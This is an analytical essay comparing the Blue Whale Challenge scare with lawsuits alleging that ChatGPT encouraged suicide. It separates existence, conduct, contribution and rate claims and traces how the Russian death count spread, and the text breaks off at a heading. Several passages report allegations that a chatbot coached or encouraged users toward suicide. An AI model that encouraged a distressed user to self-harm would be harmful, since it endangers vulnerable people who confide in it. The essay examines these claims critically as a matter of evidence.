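# The Blue Whale Challenge as a precedent for judging claims that chatbots cause suicide and self-harm

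## The two cases and the claims to be kept apart

The Blue Whale Challenge was, according to press reports from 2016 onwards, an online game that drove teenagers to suicide. In the usual account, a player joined a group on a social network, and a stranger called a "curator" set them 50 tasks over 50 days. The first tasks were harmless, such as waking in the middle of the night or watching a frightening film. Later ones involved self-injury, and on the last day the curator told the player to die by suicide.

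The story began in May 2016, when the Russian investigative newspaper Novaya Gazeta described such groups on VKontakte, the country's largest social network, and estimated that 130 children might have died because of them. Reports then spread to Ukraine, India and the United States, and the press linked hundreds of deaths to the game. In *Blue Whale*, an investigation for the BBC, Adeane (2019) concluded that the game does not seem to have existed, at least as the first reports described it. Neither journalists nor police had proved a link between the groups and a single suicide.

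Chatbots now face a similar accusation. In October 2026 at least eight US states sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Their allegations include that the chatbot coaches people to suicide (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). Four months earlier, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in a US court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In response to the states' lawsuits, OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep adding to them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

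The Blue Whale and chatbot stories both involve a new technology and a private exchange that the family discovers too late. But the claim that a technology "causes suicide" combines several claims, and a story can be wrong about one and right about another. So we can't assume from the similarity that the chatbot cases will also prove unfounded when checked, or dismiss the Blue Whale episode as a precedent just because chatbots obviously exist.

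### What "moral panic" means

Commentators often call Blue Whale a "moral panic", meaning a public reaction to a supposed threat that is out of proportion to the evidence for that threat. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term widely known with *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), his study of how Britain reacted to seaside skirmishes in the 1960s between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. In his account, a condition, episode or group comes to be "defined as a threat to societal values and interests", and the mass media present it in a stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians denounce it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. Afterwards the condition disappears from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible.

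In 1994 two other sociologists, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, turned the idea into a checklist of five criteria, which Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, sets out in their own wording:

- Concern: worry about the behaviour of some group rises, and shows in opinion polls, press coverage and lobbying.
- Hostility: people come to see the group as an enemy of respectable society. Cohen's name for such a figure is a "folk devil", and the Blue Whale curator makes a very good one.
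- Consensus: society, or at least a definite segment of it, agrees that the threat is real and serious and that the group is to blame.
- Disproportion: public concern exceeds what the objective harm would justify, often with the help of inflated or invented statistics.
- Volatility: the alarm flares up suddenly and subsides as fast.

Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks this list leaves out two things that were essential for Cohen: the moral soul-searching that goes with the alarm, and the conviction that the trouble is a symptom of something larger ("It's not just this"). Blue Whale fits the second well, since a story about a secret game could easily also be read as a story about what teenagers do online unsupervised.

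In a later introduction to the book, Cohen warned that calling something a moral panic does not imply that it does not exist. Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, give the example of methamphetamine, a harmful drug that was also the subject of a scare, with news reports of "instant addiction". They also contrast alarm over an unproven harm with denial of a real one. American newspapers of the early twentieth century warned of a "white slave" traffic for which nobody could produce a case, while the Japanese government denied that its army had forced women into prostitution in the 1930s and 1940s, although it had.

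"Moral panic" is a judgement about the size of a reaction, and nobody can make it without knowing roughly how large the harm is. Critics doubt that there is any neutral scale for this judgement, but Cohen answers that researchers can usually check the core factual claims with quite rudimentary social science. To do that, they first need to identify those claims.

### Four claims

The sentence "Blue Whale causes suicide" can be read as four different claims, and "ChatGPT causes suicide" can be read in the same four ways. Part of the evidence for the claims about chatbots is the chat log, the stored record of what a user and a chatbot wrote to each other, usually with times.

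| Claim | Blue Whale | Chatbots | Evidence that settles it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | Curators ran a game of 50 tasks in 50 days | The conversation took place as described | Accounts, devices and messages with dates; for a chatbot, the chat log |
| Conduct | Curators encouraged or assisted self-harm | The chatbot's replies encouraged or assisted self-harm | The full exchange, in order, including what came before and after the worst lines |
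| Contribution | The curators' conduct helped bring about a particular player's death or injury | The replies helped bring about a particular user's death or injury | The person's history, the timing, and a judgement of what would have happened otherwise |
| Rate | The game raised the number of suicides in a population | Chatbot use raises the number of suicides in a population | Suicide figures for comparable groups or periods, with and without exposure |

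Each of the first three claims depends on the one before it. If no game took place, no curator gave orders in it, and such orders could not have contributed to a death. Yet public arguments regularly start with the third claim. Cohen recalls the aftermath of the 1993 murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys near Liverpool. The trial judge suspected that violent videos were part of the explanation. Newspapers settled on one horror film, which the father of one of the boys had supposedly rented, and Scotland's largest video chain burnt its copies. Four months later a senior police officer disclosed that checks on the boys' homes and the rental lists showed that nobody there had watched that film or anything like it. People had been arguing about the film's effect on the boys, but the existence claim, that they had watched it, was false.

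An existence claim also needs a date. Anyone can start a game once the press has described it in detail, so a Blue Whale group from the summer of 2016 is poor evidence about deaths the previous winter.

The conduct claim means something slightly different in the two cases. Accusing a curator means accusing a person of intending harm. With a chatbot, the claim concerns the text it produced and the messages that prompted it, and it can be true even if nobody at the company wanted such a reply. A chatbot that encourages a distressed user to self-harm has a serious fault whether or not the user acts on it, which is a reason to examine conduct separately from whether it caused a death.

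The rate claim is somewhat independent of the contribution claims. To use invented numbers, if a chatbot contributed to five deaths in a year and its replies kept eight other people alive, all five contribution claims would be true, but there would still be three fewer deaths than without the chatbot. A product could also raise the total even if no investigator could say which deaths it accounted for.

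A Russian example shows how easily a claim about suicide rates can be mistaken for an established fact. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How A Teenager's Suicide Sparked Panic* reports that Anna Kuznetsova, the country's children's rights commissioner, spoke of a 57% rise in child suicides in 2016 and named "group death" games as one of the main reasons. Evgeny Andreev of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow answered that the source of the figure was unclear, because the government does not release its suicide statistics until May, and that teenage suicide rates had fallen over the previous five years. Even if the figure were correct, it would not show that the games were a main reason for the rise.

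Headlines tend to make all of these claims at once. *Online Suicide Games* (2020) lists one from the Daily Mail in 2017, about a "game linked to 130 teen deaths in Russia" that was heading for Britain. Calling it a "game" assumes that it exists, and calling it a "suicide" game makes the conduct claim. "Linked to", the only hedge, suggests contribution without quite asserting it. The figure of 130 looks like a measurement, so a reader may well infer a rate claim too.

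Chatbot headlines can blur the claims less obviously. The subtitle of an article by Cole (2026), in *'Tell Everyone'*, refers to a man who "Died by Suicide After Talking to ChatGPT". Most readers will infer a cause from "after", though the word only gives the order of events. The headline in The Straits Times is more careful, because "alleging" marks the claim as one side's account and "encouraged" describes conduct while leaving open whether it changed the outcome.

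### Why a single suicide is hard to attribute

Contribution is the hardest of the four claims to settle. Galina Mursalieva, who wrote the Novaya Gazeta article, defended it to Adeane by asking how anyone could confirm such a case. Her question is a good one, but it is a weak defence of a published number, because whoever publishes a number has the burden of supporting it.

Suicide rarely has one cause. Depression or another illness, an earlier attempt, alcohol, a bereavement, a quarrel and long isolation can all be present in the same person's life, and they act together. To say that one of these factors helped cause a death is to make a counterfactual claim, that without it, and with everything else unchanged, the person would not have died, or would not have died then. Nobody can observe what would have happened without that factor, so an investigator has to infer it from what did happen.

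Two common arguments fail this test. One is that the chatbot cannot be to blame because the person was already depressed. But if the depression and the chatbot's replies were both needed for the death, both are causes, because removing either would have prevented it. The other is that the replies must have caused the death because they were appalling. But even appalling replies may have changed nothing if the person had already decided to die.

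Whether a chatbot caused a death also depends on what the actual events are compared with. One comparison is with the same person having no chatbot, who might have called a friend, found a worse website, or talked to nobody. Another is with the same conversation but different replies, in which the chatbot declined to go along and pointed to a crisis line. The two comparisons can give opposite answers about the same death. The second is the relevant one if the complaint is about conduct, because that complaint concerns what the replies contained rather than the chatbot's availability.

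Cause and effect can also run the other way. Adeane suggests that teenagers with depression, some of them already suicidal, may have been drawn to groups that discussed suicide, and that they used the same pictures of whales to express how they felt. Joining a group would then be a result of the danger they were already in. Likewise, a person may write to a chatbot because they are already in crisis. The replies could still do harm, since someone in that state may be especially vulnerable to a bad one.

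Even if chatbots cause some suicides, it may be impossible to tell which ones. In an invented example, 20 of 100,000 people in similar distress would die by suicide within a year without a chatbot, and 30 would if all of them used one. If the chatbot saves none of the 20, ten of the 30 deaths would not have happened without it. Yet all 30 files might look much the same, with the same illnesses and the same kind of conversation. Researchers could detect the ten extra deaths with a good study of the whole population and still be unable to identify any of the ten people.

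### What a verified death requires

Here, a verified death is one that investigators with access to the records have tied to the alleged cause. They need not be certain that the person would have lived without it, but they need much more than a resemblance between the death and the alleged pattern.

A claim that something caused a suicide requires an identified person and an official finding that the death was a suicide. A tally of press reports does not reliably supply either. Records from that person's own devices or accounts must show contact with the alleged cause before the death, and someone has to check that the messages are genuine and complete. The messages must contain the alleged conduct. Finally, investigators need reasons to think the conduct mattered, such as a plan that first appears in the exchange or a change of mind that follows a particular reply. They also have to look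 for evidence against this, such as an attempt that predates the first message. The family's account is important evidence at this last stage, but it cannot be the only evidence, because grief and a lawsuit both push towards a single explanation.

One American case falls short of this standard. A sixteen-year-old girl in Georgia had finished some large paintings at school shortly before her death. Adeane writes that her family learned of the Blue Whale Challenge only after she died, and then saw a meaning in the paintings, which appeared to show blue whales. The paintings fit the theory that she was playing the game, but they fit equally well with her having seen a popular image online or liking whales. Messages from a curator would have distinguished the first explanation from the other two.

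A lack of verified deaths is stronger or weaker evidence depending on who has looked for them and what they examined. If police have searched the phones and found no curator, that counts heavily against the story. But finding no verified deaths proves very little when the records are on a company's servers and no outsider has read them.

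## How the Blue Whale death count was made and spread

The number that made Blue Whale famous, 130 dead teenagers, started as a bereaved father's tally of press reports. Evgeny Berg, a reporter at the independent Russian news site Meduza, told Adeane that he had traced it to Sergey Pestov, whose daughter died by suicide at the end of 2015. Another girl from the same city, Ryazan, died a little over two weeks later. When the parents went through the girls' VKontakte accounts, they found that both had belonged to similar groups, with posts about suicide and many mentions of blue whales. Pestov and his wife founded an organisation called Saving Children from Cybercrime and produced a brochure implying that foreign intelligence was inciting Russian children to suicide. Pestov also searched the media and other open sources for child suicides anywhere in Russia that he thought were connected to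 such groups, and counted 130.

Invented deaths were already circulating by then. Many posts in the groups concerned a teenager from Russia's Far East, known online as Rina Palenkova, who had died by suicide in November 2015 and whose last selfie collected 400,000 likes. The Moscow folklorists Arkhipova, Volkova and colleagues (2017) found in *«Группы смерти»* ("Death Groups") that two group administrators both claimed she had died as part of a quest in one of their groups. The folklorists suspect that the idea of a game leading to suicide came from this attempt to profit from her fame. BuzzFeed News recounts that a list of supposed victims circulated on VKontakte in December 2015, and that many of the people on it then posted that they were alive. Someone counting deaths from open sources that winter could easily have included a few such cases.

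Galina Mursalieva's article "Death Groups" appeared in Novaya Gazeta on 16 May 2016. She wrote that "we counted 130 suicides of children" from November 2015 to April 2016 and that "almost all of them were members of the same group on the internet". According to Snopes, an American fact-checking site, the article tied "at least" 80 of the deaths to the games. Most of those who repeated these figures kept only the total. Two days later The Moscow Times (2016) summarised the article as claiming that the groups had led to the deaths of 130 minors. IBTimes UK's *The Groups of Death* had 130 in the headline and "hundreds of deaths" in the text. A 2017 report on MGR Online, a Thai news site, was more careful, saying that members of the groups had put pressure on "several dozen" of the 130.

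Mursalieva told Adeane that Berg's account was "absolutely wrong". She said the figure rested on the conclusions of over 200 parents who had lost children, and that Pestov had only helped for a while. She had worked on the story for months, had checked many things and saw no reason to distrust the parents. She published because she thought investigators were not taking the deaths seriously enough.

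If she is right, the figure is better supported than Berg suggests. Parents know that their child has died and can often open the child's account, so reports from 200 of them are decent evidence that many of the dead had visited such groups, but much weaker evidence of what the groups did. Arkhipova and colleagues noticed that bereaved parents kept insisting that a normal, cheerful child could not have wanted to die and that someone must have forced the child. The folklorists read this as an understandable defence against guilt. Parents who join a network because they suspect the internet are also unlikely to be typical of bereaved parents. And "over 200 parents" does not explain why the count came to 130, though some of them were presumably couples.

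### Why shared membership does not show a cause

The article's main evidence was that the dead children had belonged to the same groups. Meduza objected at the time, as Adeane did later, that the children might have joined the groups because they were already suicidal. Whichever came first, the inference that the groups caused the deaths has two other problems.

One flaw in the death count is that it lacks a comparison with teenagers who did not die. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one teenager in ten reads these groups and that the groups influence nobody. The groups attract unhappy teenagers, so their readers are five times as likely as other teenagers to die by suicide. Readers would then account for about 36% of all teenage suicides. A journalist who checked the accounts of the dead would find signs of the groups in more than a third of them, even though the groups had caused none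 of the deaths.

The other problem is how Pestov chose his cases. According to Berg, Pestov counted deaths that he believed were connected to the groups. If he chose deaths because the person was a member, it is not surprising that almost everyone on his list was a member.

Russia's existing rate of suicide among minors could explain the total. Snopes gives 461 suicides of minors in Russia in 2013, or about 230 in six months, so anyone collecting press reports over half a year could reach 130 without any game.

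Mursalieva also thought she had found signs of a plan. *Social networks of death*, a study of the affair by Yablokov, a scholar of Russian conspiracy theories, describes a map of Russia with strange symbols that she used to predict the cities where the next deaths would occur. The folklorists Arkhipova and colleagues recognised ciphers, hidden coordinates and odd instructions as standard features of alternate reality games, online puzzles whose players never quite know whether they are playing. They compare the map to the legend of Cicada 3301, a secret organisation that supposedly recruited clever people through cryptographic riddles. Mursalieva's article quoted two experts, one of whom was her son, a psychologist.

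The Novaya Gazeta article was still very widely read. The newspaper told Adeane that it had drawn over 1.5 million views, while Yablokov says it had reached about 3.5 million users by July 2017. Growth over time can't explain the difference, because Adeane reported the lower figure later, in 2019.

### Two waves in Russia

Some officials had been campaigning on the issue before the article came out. The League for a Safe Internet, a pro-Kremlin group, asked the Interior Ministry in December 2015 to investigate organised suicide. Yelena Mizulina, an ultraconservative lawmaker, took up the subject in January, and by the end of that month schools had been told to act. The press paid little attention until late April, when Mizulina demanded that courts treat internet use as an aggravating circumstance in cases of incitement to suicide.

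Mursalieva's article gave this campaign a number and a national audience. The Moscow Times' *Russian Official Calls for Laws Against Online Suicide Groups* (2016) reports that Mizulina called for new laws against the groups on the day the article appeared. Within two days Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator, had blocked some of them. On 20 May the Investigative Committee, Russia's main body for serious crime, opened a criminal case. Its announcement, Investigative Committee of Russia's *In Saint Petersburg, probe launched in inciting teenagers to commit suicides* (2016), gives press reports from that month as the starting point. Journalists could then cite the criminal case to support the story that had led to it.

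Other Russian journalists quickly objected. Global Voices' *Russian Media and Internet Users Debate the Ethics of Reporting* quotes the columnist Oleg Kashin, who thought Mursalieva did not understand how people communicate on VKontakte. Novaya Gazeta suspended its deputy editor over the methods used in a follow-up investigation. Interest declined after 21 May, and by mid-June Roskomnadzor had closed all the main groups.

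The second wave was much bigger. In a database of Russian media, Arkhipova and colleagues counted about 8 publications a day on the subject before November 2016, when police arrested Philipp Budeikin, an administrator of one of the groups. The arrest prompted almost a thousand publications in a single day, after which the average settled at about 48. The average rose to 271 a day from 1 February 2017, and 15,500 texts appeared in February and March.

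The game acquired its rules during this second wave. Adeane credits Mursalieva's article with the 50 tasks, but the folklorists point out that she mentioned 50 days and no number of tasks. The earliest list of daily tasks they could find appeared on a Vladivostok news site on 31 January 2017. Three weeks later Nikolai Sobolev, a video blogger with more than two million subscribers, published a warning that included the 50 tasks, and this version reached children and teenagers. The 130 deaths had all happened by the end of April 2016, nine months before the Vladivostok list, so a 2017 headline connecting them with a 50-task game attached the death count to rules that appeared later.

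### A circle of sources

*Death Groups*, an English presentation of research by Arkhipova, Volkova and colleagues, depicts the panic as a cycle that runs from activists and media to politicians, police, doctors and schools, and then to parents. These people had different interests but shared a vocabulary and repeated one another's claims.

The rumour about payment shows how this worked. On 2 and 3 March 2017 guests on a talk show on Channel One, the main state television channel, said that the organisers paid curators for every child who died, and more for the "best" children. Another national channel, NTV, ran a similar report on 5 March. A few days later the governor of Ulyanovsk told his regional security council that the organisers paid double for a gifted child. By 14 March a Moscow head teacher was talking about a worldwide betting pool. These claims probably all went back to the same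 few broadcasts, but a parent who heard them from television, a governor and a head teacher would seem to have several sources.

Politicians also contributed statistics. The children's rights commissioner, Anna Kuznetsova, announced her disputed 57% rise in child suicides on 20 March. Meduza's *Russia’s Children’s Rights Commissioner has announced a sharp increase in suicides* (2017) notes that Irina Yarovaya, a deputy speaker of parliament, had made a similar claim in February. In April Kommersant (2017), a Russian daily, covered a study that described the reported rise as exaggerated. The figure nevertheless appears as fact in Riddle's *What can be done about Russia’s Child Suicide Epidemic?*, which is otherwise scathing about the authorities.

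Schools and police could generate new cases by looking for them. *In Krasnoyarsk, suicide of teen urged to kill herself*, a notice from the Investigative Committee of Russia, describes two linked cases. The first was about an attempt to talk a 13-year-old boy into suicide. After the news came out, teachers in every school in Krasnoyarsk spoke to their pupils, and during one of these talks they noticed signs of self-injury on a 16-year-old girl. They told her parents and the police, and investigators opened a second case. The girl may well have needed help, and it is good that somebody noticed. But some teenagers injure themselves whether or not there is a game, and teachers across a city will find them when they start looking, so the number of "Blue Whale cases" can rise without any increase in the number of children in trouble.

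Parents' reports had a similar effect. According to the study in Kommersant, a psychologist working for the police said that several parents in one district had accused older pupils of drawing their children into the game. Police checks confirmed none of these accusations.

### Three ways to make a warning convincing

Why did people pass these warnings on? Arkhipova and colleagues describe three techniques that gave a warning authority.

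The simplest way to make a warning convincing was to cite someone the reader already trusted. In March 2017, parents' chat groups received a message about a police letter that had supposedly arrived at school that day. According to the message, a group called "Whale" was planning a mass suicide of 5,000 people on Sunday, and parents should not let their children go anywhere alone. The sender asked for "maximum repost". Police in several regions said that such messages were fake. Other warnings cited a friend of a friend, such as a colleague whose daughter had eight classmates in the groups. Worried parents could not easily check either kind of warning at short notice.

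A second technique was to imitate an official text. The folklorists' example is a warning on official letterhead that cited a letter from the Interior Ministry but contained ordinary rumour. When a journalist asked about the letter, the person answering for the warning admitted that there was none. The person said that the information had come from the internet and nobody had checked it, but that the aim had been to prevent harm.

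The third was the outright fabrication of a document from a person or organisation that never existed. Viewers of the Channel One talk show saw a "contract" for the purchase of a child's soul. It had numbered clauses and blanks for a document number and date, like a real legal form.

Sincere people spread false warnings partly because they want to prevent harm. A parent who receives one may reasonably forward it, since doing so seems harmless and could save a life if the warning is true. But when thousands of people reason this way, a false warning spreads widely, and each new recipient sees that many others have taken it seriously.

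### The story abroad

The story reached Central Asia at the end of January 2017. According to Global Voices' *Whale-Themed ‘Suicide Groups’ Present Opportunity for Internet Crackdown in Central Asia*, the Kyrgyz branch of Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, was the first to publish articles on the game's "arrival", and a government-backed television channel in Kazakhstan followed a day later. The press in both countries could identify only one student who might have died because of the game, and Kazakh police later ruled out the game as the cause. Even this sceptical account wrongly credits the original article to Gazeta.ru, a different Russian outlet.

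British papers had printed the figure of 130 deaths in 2016, but the tabloids took up the "suicide game" in earnest during the second Russian wave. When BuzzFeed News asked The Sun about its two stories, a spokesperson said the facts came from "one of Russia's most reputable publications". Novaya Gazeta had earned that reputation by exposing abuses of power, but that didn't make its count correct. Meduza had published its objections on 17 May 2016, one day after Novaya Gazeta's article and months before The Sun's stories, so The Sun's reporters could have found them.

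Some outlets mentioned the doubts. IBTimes UK's *Russia*, written after two girls died in Siberia in February 2017, warned that some media questioned the story, but its headline still reported a "death cult" and up to 130 suicides.

In May 2017 an Italian television programme linked the game to an unrelated suicide in Livorno and presented footage of adults as evidence about teenagers. Ten days later the Italian police had 70 reports of suspected cases. That year Indian media also attributed a series of deaths and injuries to the game, and several internet providers in India temporarily blocked VKontakte. These new cases made the old figure look more credible because the game now seemed to be killing children in several countries. But foreign reporters had usually started with the Russian story and then looked for similar local deaths, so their cases were not independent evidence.

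### Bans and new laws

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology asked several internet companies to remove all links to the game. They had little to remove, because Blue Whale was not an app or a website. The government later gave the Supreme Court much the same explanation for why it could not ban the game.

Other authorities acted against whatever they could. A court in Almaty, Kazakhstan's largest city, banned the distribution of foreign material that encouraged children to kill themselves. Kyrgyz police had a travel agency paint over a mural of a beluga whale, and pupils in Kyrgyzstan said officers checked their phones. Bangladesh's High Court ordered a six-month ban on special night-time internet packages. Officials in Krasnodar, in southern Russia, ordered shops to withdraw a brand of chewing gum because its "truth or dare" promotion reminded people of the Blue Whale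 tasks.

In March 2017 President Putin called for harsher punishment for incitement to suicide, and that summer he signed amendments that added three articles to Russia's criminal code. They cover persuading or helping a person to die by suicide, organising activity that encourages suicide, and drawing a minor into acts that endanger life. The older offence required threats, cruelty or systematic humiliation, so a stranger who coaxed a teenager in a friendly way might have escaped prosecution. A legislature had good reason to close that gap whether or not anyone had ever run a 50-day game, so the new law is not evidence that the game existed.

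Other proposals were less closely tied to suicide. Legislators in the Leningrad region wanted to keep children under 14 off the internet and require a passport from older users. The Investigative Committee had already called for constant monitoring of social media groups in August 2016 (The Moscow Times, 2016). When it announced Budeikin's arrest that November, it accused VKontakte's managers of doing too little (The Moscow Times, 2016).

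Yablokov thinks the scare was most useful to the Russian state because restrictions on the internet could now look like an answer to parents' demands. In his account, the authorities had been trying to control the internet for years, especially after the opposition used it to organise from 2011 onwards. Novaya Gazeta, a newspaper that often exposed the regime's crimes, then published a story about anonymous "puppet masters" who were killing children online. On state-aligned television, an NTV documentary blamed Ukrainian hackers, and Channel One talk shows developed the theme. The parliamentary deputy Vitaly Milonov called the groups a tool of information warfare against Russia.

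Yablokov's best evidence is a comparison with 2012, when state television also covered teenage suicide at length. That year's talk shows blamed computer addiction and a lack of parental control, and nobody suggested a foreign plot. He attributes the change to the Kremlin's growing need to justify its laws. Another possible explanation is that in 2012 no respected newspaper had supplied the presenters with a conspiracy theory. But the timing somewhat supports Yablokov's explanation. Arkhipova and colleagues found that a month after the article, Channel One was still discussing families, schools and the shortage of psychological help, and that talk of a world conspiracy began only in the autumn.

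The folklorists disagree with him mainly in emphasis. They found that video bloggers, volunteers and parents' chat groups, many with no connection to the state, did much to build the panic. The government seems to have made use of the scare, but there is much less evidence that it planned the scare. Global Voices describes similar opportunism in Central Asia. One day before the Almaty ruling, Kazakhstan's interior minister called for a law requiring social networks to keep Kazakh users' data inside the country, a measure with no obvious bearing on suicide.

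### The Momo scare

From July 2018 a similar story circulated about "Momo", a bulging-eyed figure who supposedly sent children threatening messages with increasingly dangerous instructions. Media around the world linked suicides to it, again without solid evidence. In Britain the story took off in early 2019, after a mother posted a warning in her local Facebook group. She had seen no evidence of the game herself, but her son had heard rumours at school. Schools and several police forces issued warnings, and an MP raised the matter in parliament. An article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, reports that one children's organisation had more enquiries from the press than from parents. It also criticises researchers for accepting Blue Whale and its link to suicides as fact, and credits journalists with the most critical work.

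Russian schools faced a similar scare in 2021. On 2 March, the Moscow Department of Education asked them to warn parents that TikTok was encouraging children to take part in a mass suicide on 3 March. Slovokhotova (2021) explains in *TikTok wants to kill our children* that the warning was false.

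## What investigators found when they checked

Russian reporters were the first to check the story, and they went to the administrators of the groups. The news site Lenta.ru found the creator of Sea of Whales, one of the best-known groups, in one day. According to Snopes, he said that Philipp Budeikin, who ran a group called f57, had launched the myth of a suicidal "sect" to gain subscribers and then advertisers. Budeikin also sold reposts, videos and copies of Rina Palenkova's page. The creator of Sea of Whales said he had copied the idea after seeing the hype, and that he wanted to talk teenagers out of suicide. His stated motive is hard to take on trust, because the press had just accused his group of killing children. According to The Moscow Times, Lenta.ru still reported that the hunt for likes had led to some suicides, though not to hundreds. Even that smaller claim needs at least one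 identified person to support it.

Evgeny Berg of Meduza, who traced the figure of 130 to one father, also talked to Budeikin's friends. Adeane reports that they told Berg that Budeikin had filled his groups with shocking material to collect followers, and then advertised his own music to them. A rival administrator gave a similar account of his motive. But Budeikin's friends may not have known what he wrote to strangers in private messages.

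In February 2017 a correspondent for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), a broadcaster funded by the US government, tried to join the game. *Teen 'Suicide Games' Send Shudders Through Russian-Speaking World* (2017) describes how the correspondent set up a VKontakte profile for an imaginary 15-year-old girl and asked to play. A curator answered that she could not leave once she had begun, that people would come after her if she tried, and that she would die at the end. The first task was to injure herself. The correspondent sent a doctored photograph, and the curator stopped replying. Another curator described 50 tasks over 50 days and promised to send the first at 4:20 in the morning, but VKontakte blocked the account before then.

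By early 2017, people calling themselves curators were telling someone they believed was a child to self-harm. Over about a week, the correspondent, posing as a girl, reached several of them and more than a dozen people who said they were playing or had played. The correspondent also encountered many "dolphins", volunteers who urged the girl to seek help. Many dolphins posed as curators so that players would listen to them, so a message from a "curator" in a screenshot might have been written by someone trying to stop the game.

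RFE/RL also looked at dozens of suicides and attempts in Russia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan that the press and officials had provisionally linked to the game over about six months. It found no conclusive tie in any of them. In one widely reported case, the death of a 19-year-old in Kazakhstan, the victim's uncle said that internet games had nothing to do with it. Relatives may not know what a young person did online, whether they blame the game or deny its role. But if the family denies a link and nobody has produced a message showing one, there is little basis for reporting it.

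### Nine months inside the groups

Arkhipova and colleagues, the Moscow folklorists, spent much longer in the groups. Right after the Novaya Gazeta article, one of them joined about 50 groups, most of those accessible at the time, and observed them until February 2017. The researcher admitted to being an anthropologist if asked, and did only the tasks needed to get in, such as posting a hashtag.

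In May 2016 the groups' members were mostly waiting. The press had said that the groups gave each member a number in a queue for suicide and a date, but the researcher received these in only three of the 50 groups. In one chat, 13 teenagers aged 14 and 15 discussed school, family and love, and occasionally complained of suicidal thoughts. The chat continued after the authorities blocked its group on 20 May, and in the last conversation, on 9 June, the members reflected that none of them had died by suicide. Members of another group spent their time waiting for a game that never started, and Arkhipova and colleagues write that the whole game at that stage consisted of trying to guess what the game was.

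A more worrying conversation, over Skype, was with the young woman who ran a group called Dead Souls F57. She told the researcher that nobody had to do anything on their date and that the point was to talk and help one another. When the researcher asked whether she would help someone to die, she said that she would first ask about the problem and try to solve it, but that if the person insisted, "we'll simply help". The folklorists suspect that administrators had begun to shift responsibility to their members after the accusations in the press. Her offer is still evidence for the conduct claim, because there were suicidal teenagers in her group, though there is no sign that anyone accepted it.

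By February 2017 the press had published the 50 tasks, and anyone could play the curator. One curator wrote to the researcher from a two-week-old account and demanded self-injury in the second message. Another, whose page was full of school photographs and children's drawings, seemed to be between 10 and 12 years old and threatened to kill the researcher's parents. When the researcher ignored the tasks, the only consequence was an occasional exclusion from a chat. Curators threatened with a call to the police dropped the role at once and begged the player not to tell their parents or school.

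The folklorists sorted these encounters by whether the curator and the player were each serious. They never recorded the version in the news reports, in which a curator really tries to cause a death and a player really obeys. In nearly all the cases the researcher met in the groups, the curator was pretending and the player was serious. In many examples from video bloggers, both were pretending. This is strong evidence against a hidden mastermind but weaker evidence against danger, because a child who obeys a pretend order can be hurt just as badly.

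Arkhipova told Adeane that all the curators were children aged 12 to 14, and the team's English slides give the same ages. The full Russian report makes a narrower claim. Of the 51 people who approached the researcher as curators or in search of tasks, nobody whose age the team could learn was over 15. For many of them, the only evidence of age was what they wrote. An adult who manipulated children would lie about being an adult, and would probably avoid an anthropologist. The fieldwork also began after the article, so it can't show what administrators had been doing the previous winter.

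Even a count of dangerous groups would have been unreliable, because a group that tried to rescue players was also blocked for suspected promotion of suicide. The 13-year-old girl who ran it said she had helped 17 people. In February she offered to help the researcher, whom she mistook for a player, and by early March her group was gone.

### The Indian committee

The most systematic check of individual cases took place in India in 2017. The Home Ministry set up a committee to investigate every suicide or attempted suicide that allegedly involved Blue Whale. At the end of October, a government lawyer told the Supreme Court that about 28 cases connected with such games had been reported, according to Firstpost (2018), an Indian news site.

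The court's order in *Sneha Kalita v. Union of India & Anr* (2017) lists 17 committee members. (Firstpost gives seven, which looks like a mistake.) They came from the Home Ministry, the electronics ministry, the domestic intelligence service, several police forces and CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team. Their job was to do a technical analysis of the computers and phones police had seized.

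*Menace of Blue Whale Game* (2018), the electronics ministry's written answer to parliament of 7 February, describes the committee's investigation. The committee analysed internet, device and social media activity, call records and other forensic evidence, and spoke to survivors. It "could not establish any involvement" of the game in any of the incidents reported to it. CERT-In had reported the same result in interim findings on 24 October 2017.

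Failing to establish a link to the game in any of the 28 Indian cases is weaker than ruling one out. How much weaker depends on how much evidence a real case would have left. The game as described should leave a lot, since a player would have received instructions for seven weeks and sent back photographs as proof. Suppose, cautiously, that investigators had only an even chance of finding recognisable traces of a real case. The chance of missing every real case would then be about one in a thousand if there were ten, and one in two if there were only one. The result therefore makes it very unlikely that the game was behind a large share of the Indian cases, but it is much weaker evidence that the game was behind none of them.

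That calculation assumes that the committee would miss each case for a separate reason. But a single obstacle could have hidden them all, for example if the committee could read what was on the phones but could not obtain deleted messages from VKontakte. Neither the written answer nor the court order lists the cases, gives the number of devices the committee opened, or states whether any foreign company gave it records. Without a list of cases, an outsider can't tell whether the committee examined all 28 or match its finding to a particular newspaper story. The committee spoke to survivors, but the written answer does not include what they said.

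Going by their titles, the committee's members were administrators, police officers, intelligence officers and technologists, and none was a psychiatrist. When the petitioners' lawyer complained that the committee lacked scientists and other experts, the attorney general replied that it had scientists. These were two electronics ministry officials who held the rank of "Scientist". The members were suited to investigating whether a curator had written to a child, but less suited to judging how much such messages had mattered. They never reached that second question because they found no involvement to assess.

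Indian investigators had records to check. Blue Whale was supposed to have happened on phones, the police had phones, and a committee searched them. It did not find the game there, which weakened the story. The existence of chat logs therefore isn't enough to distinguish the chatbot cases from Blue Whale. But where a log does contain the alleged conversation, a sceptic can't cite the Indian result against it.

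The finding had little effect on policy. In the affidavit that reported it to the Supreme Court, the government also affirmed that children were sharing the game in "secretive groups" and that its creators sought out depressed players. On 27 October, three days after the interim findings, the court described the 50 steps as dangerous to life and suggested that state television warn the public. On 20 November it ordered state governments to raise awareness in schools, but said a campaign could be about the dignity of life rather than the game. Officials may have thought that a warning could do no harm. The Indian Supreme Court's statements do not prove that the game existed, because the government had just told the judges it could not connect the game to a single case.

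### The case against Philipp Budeikin

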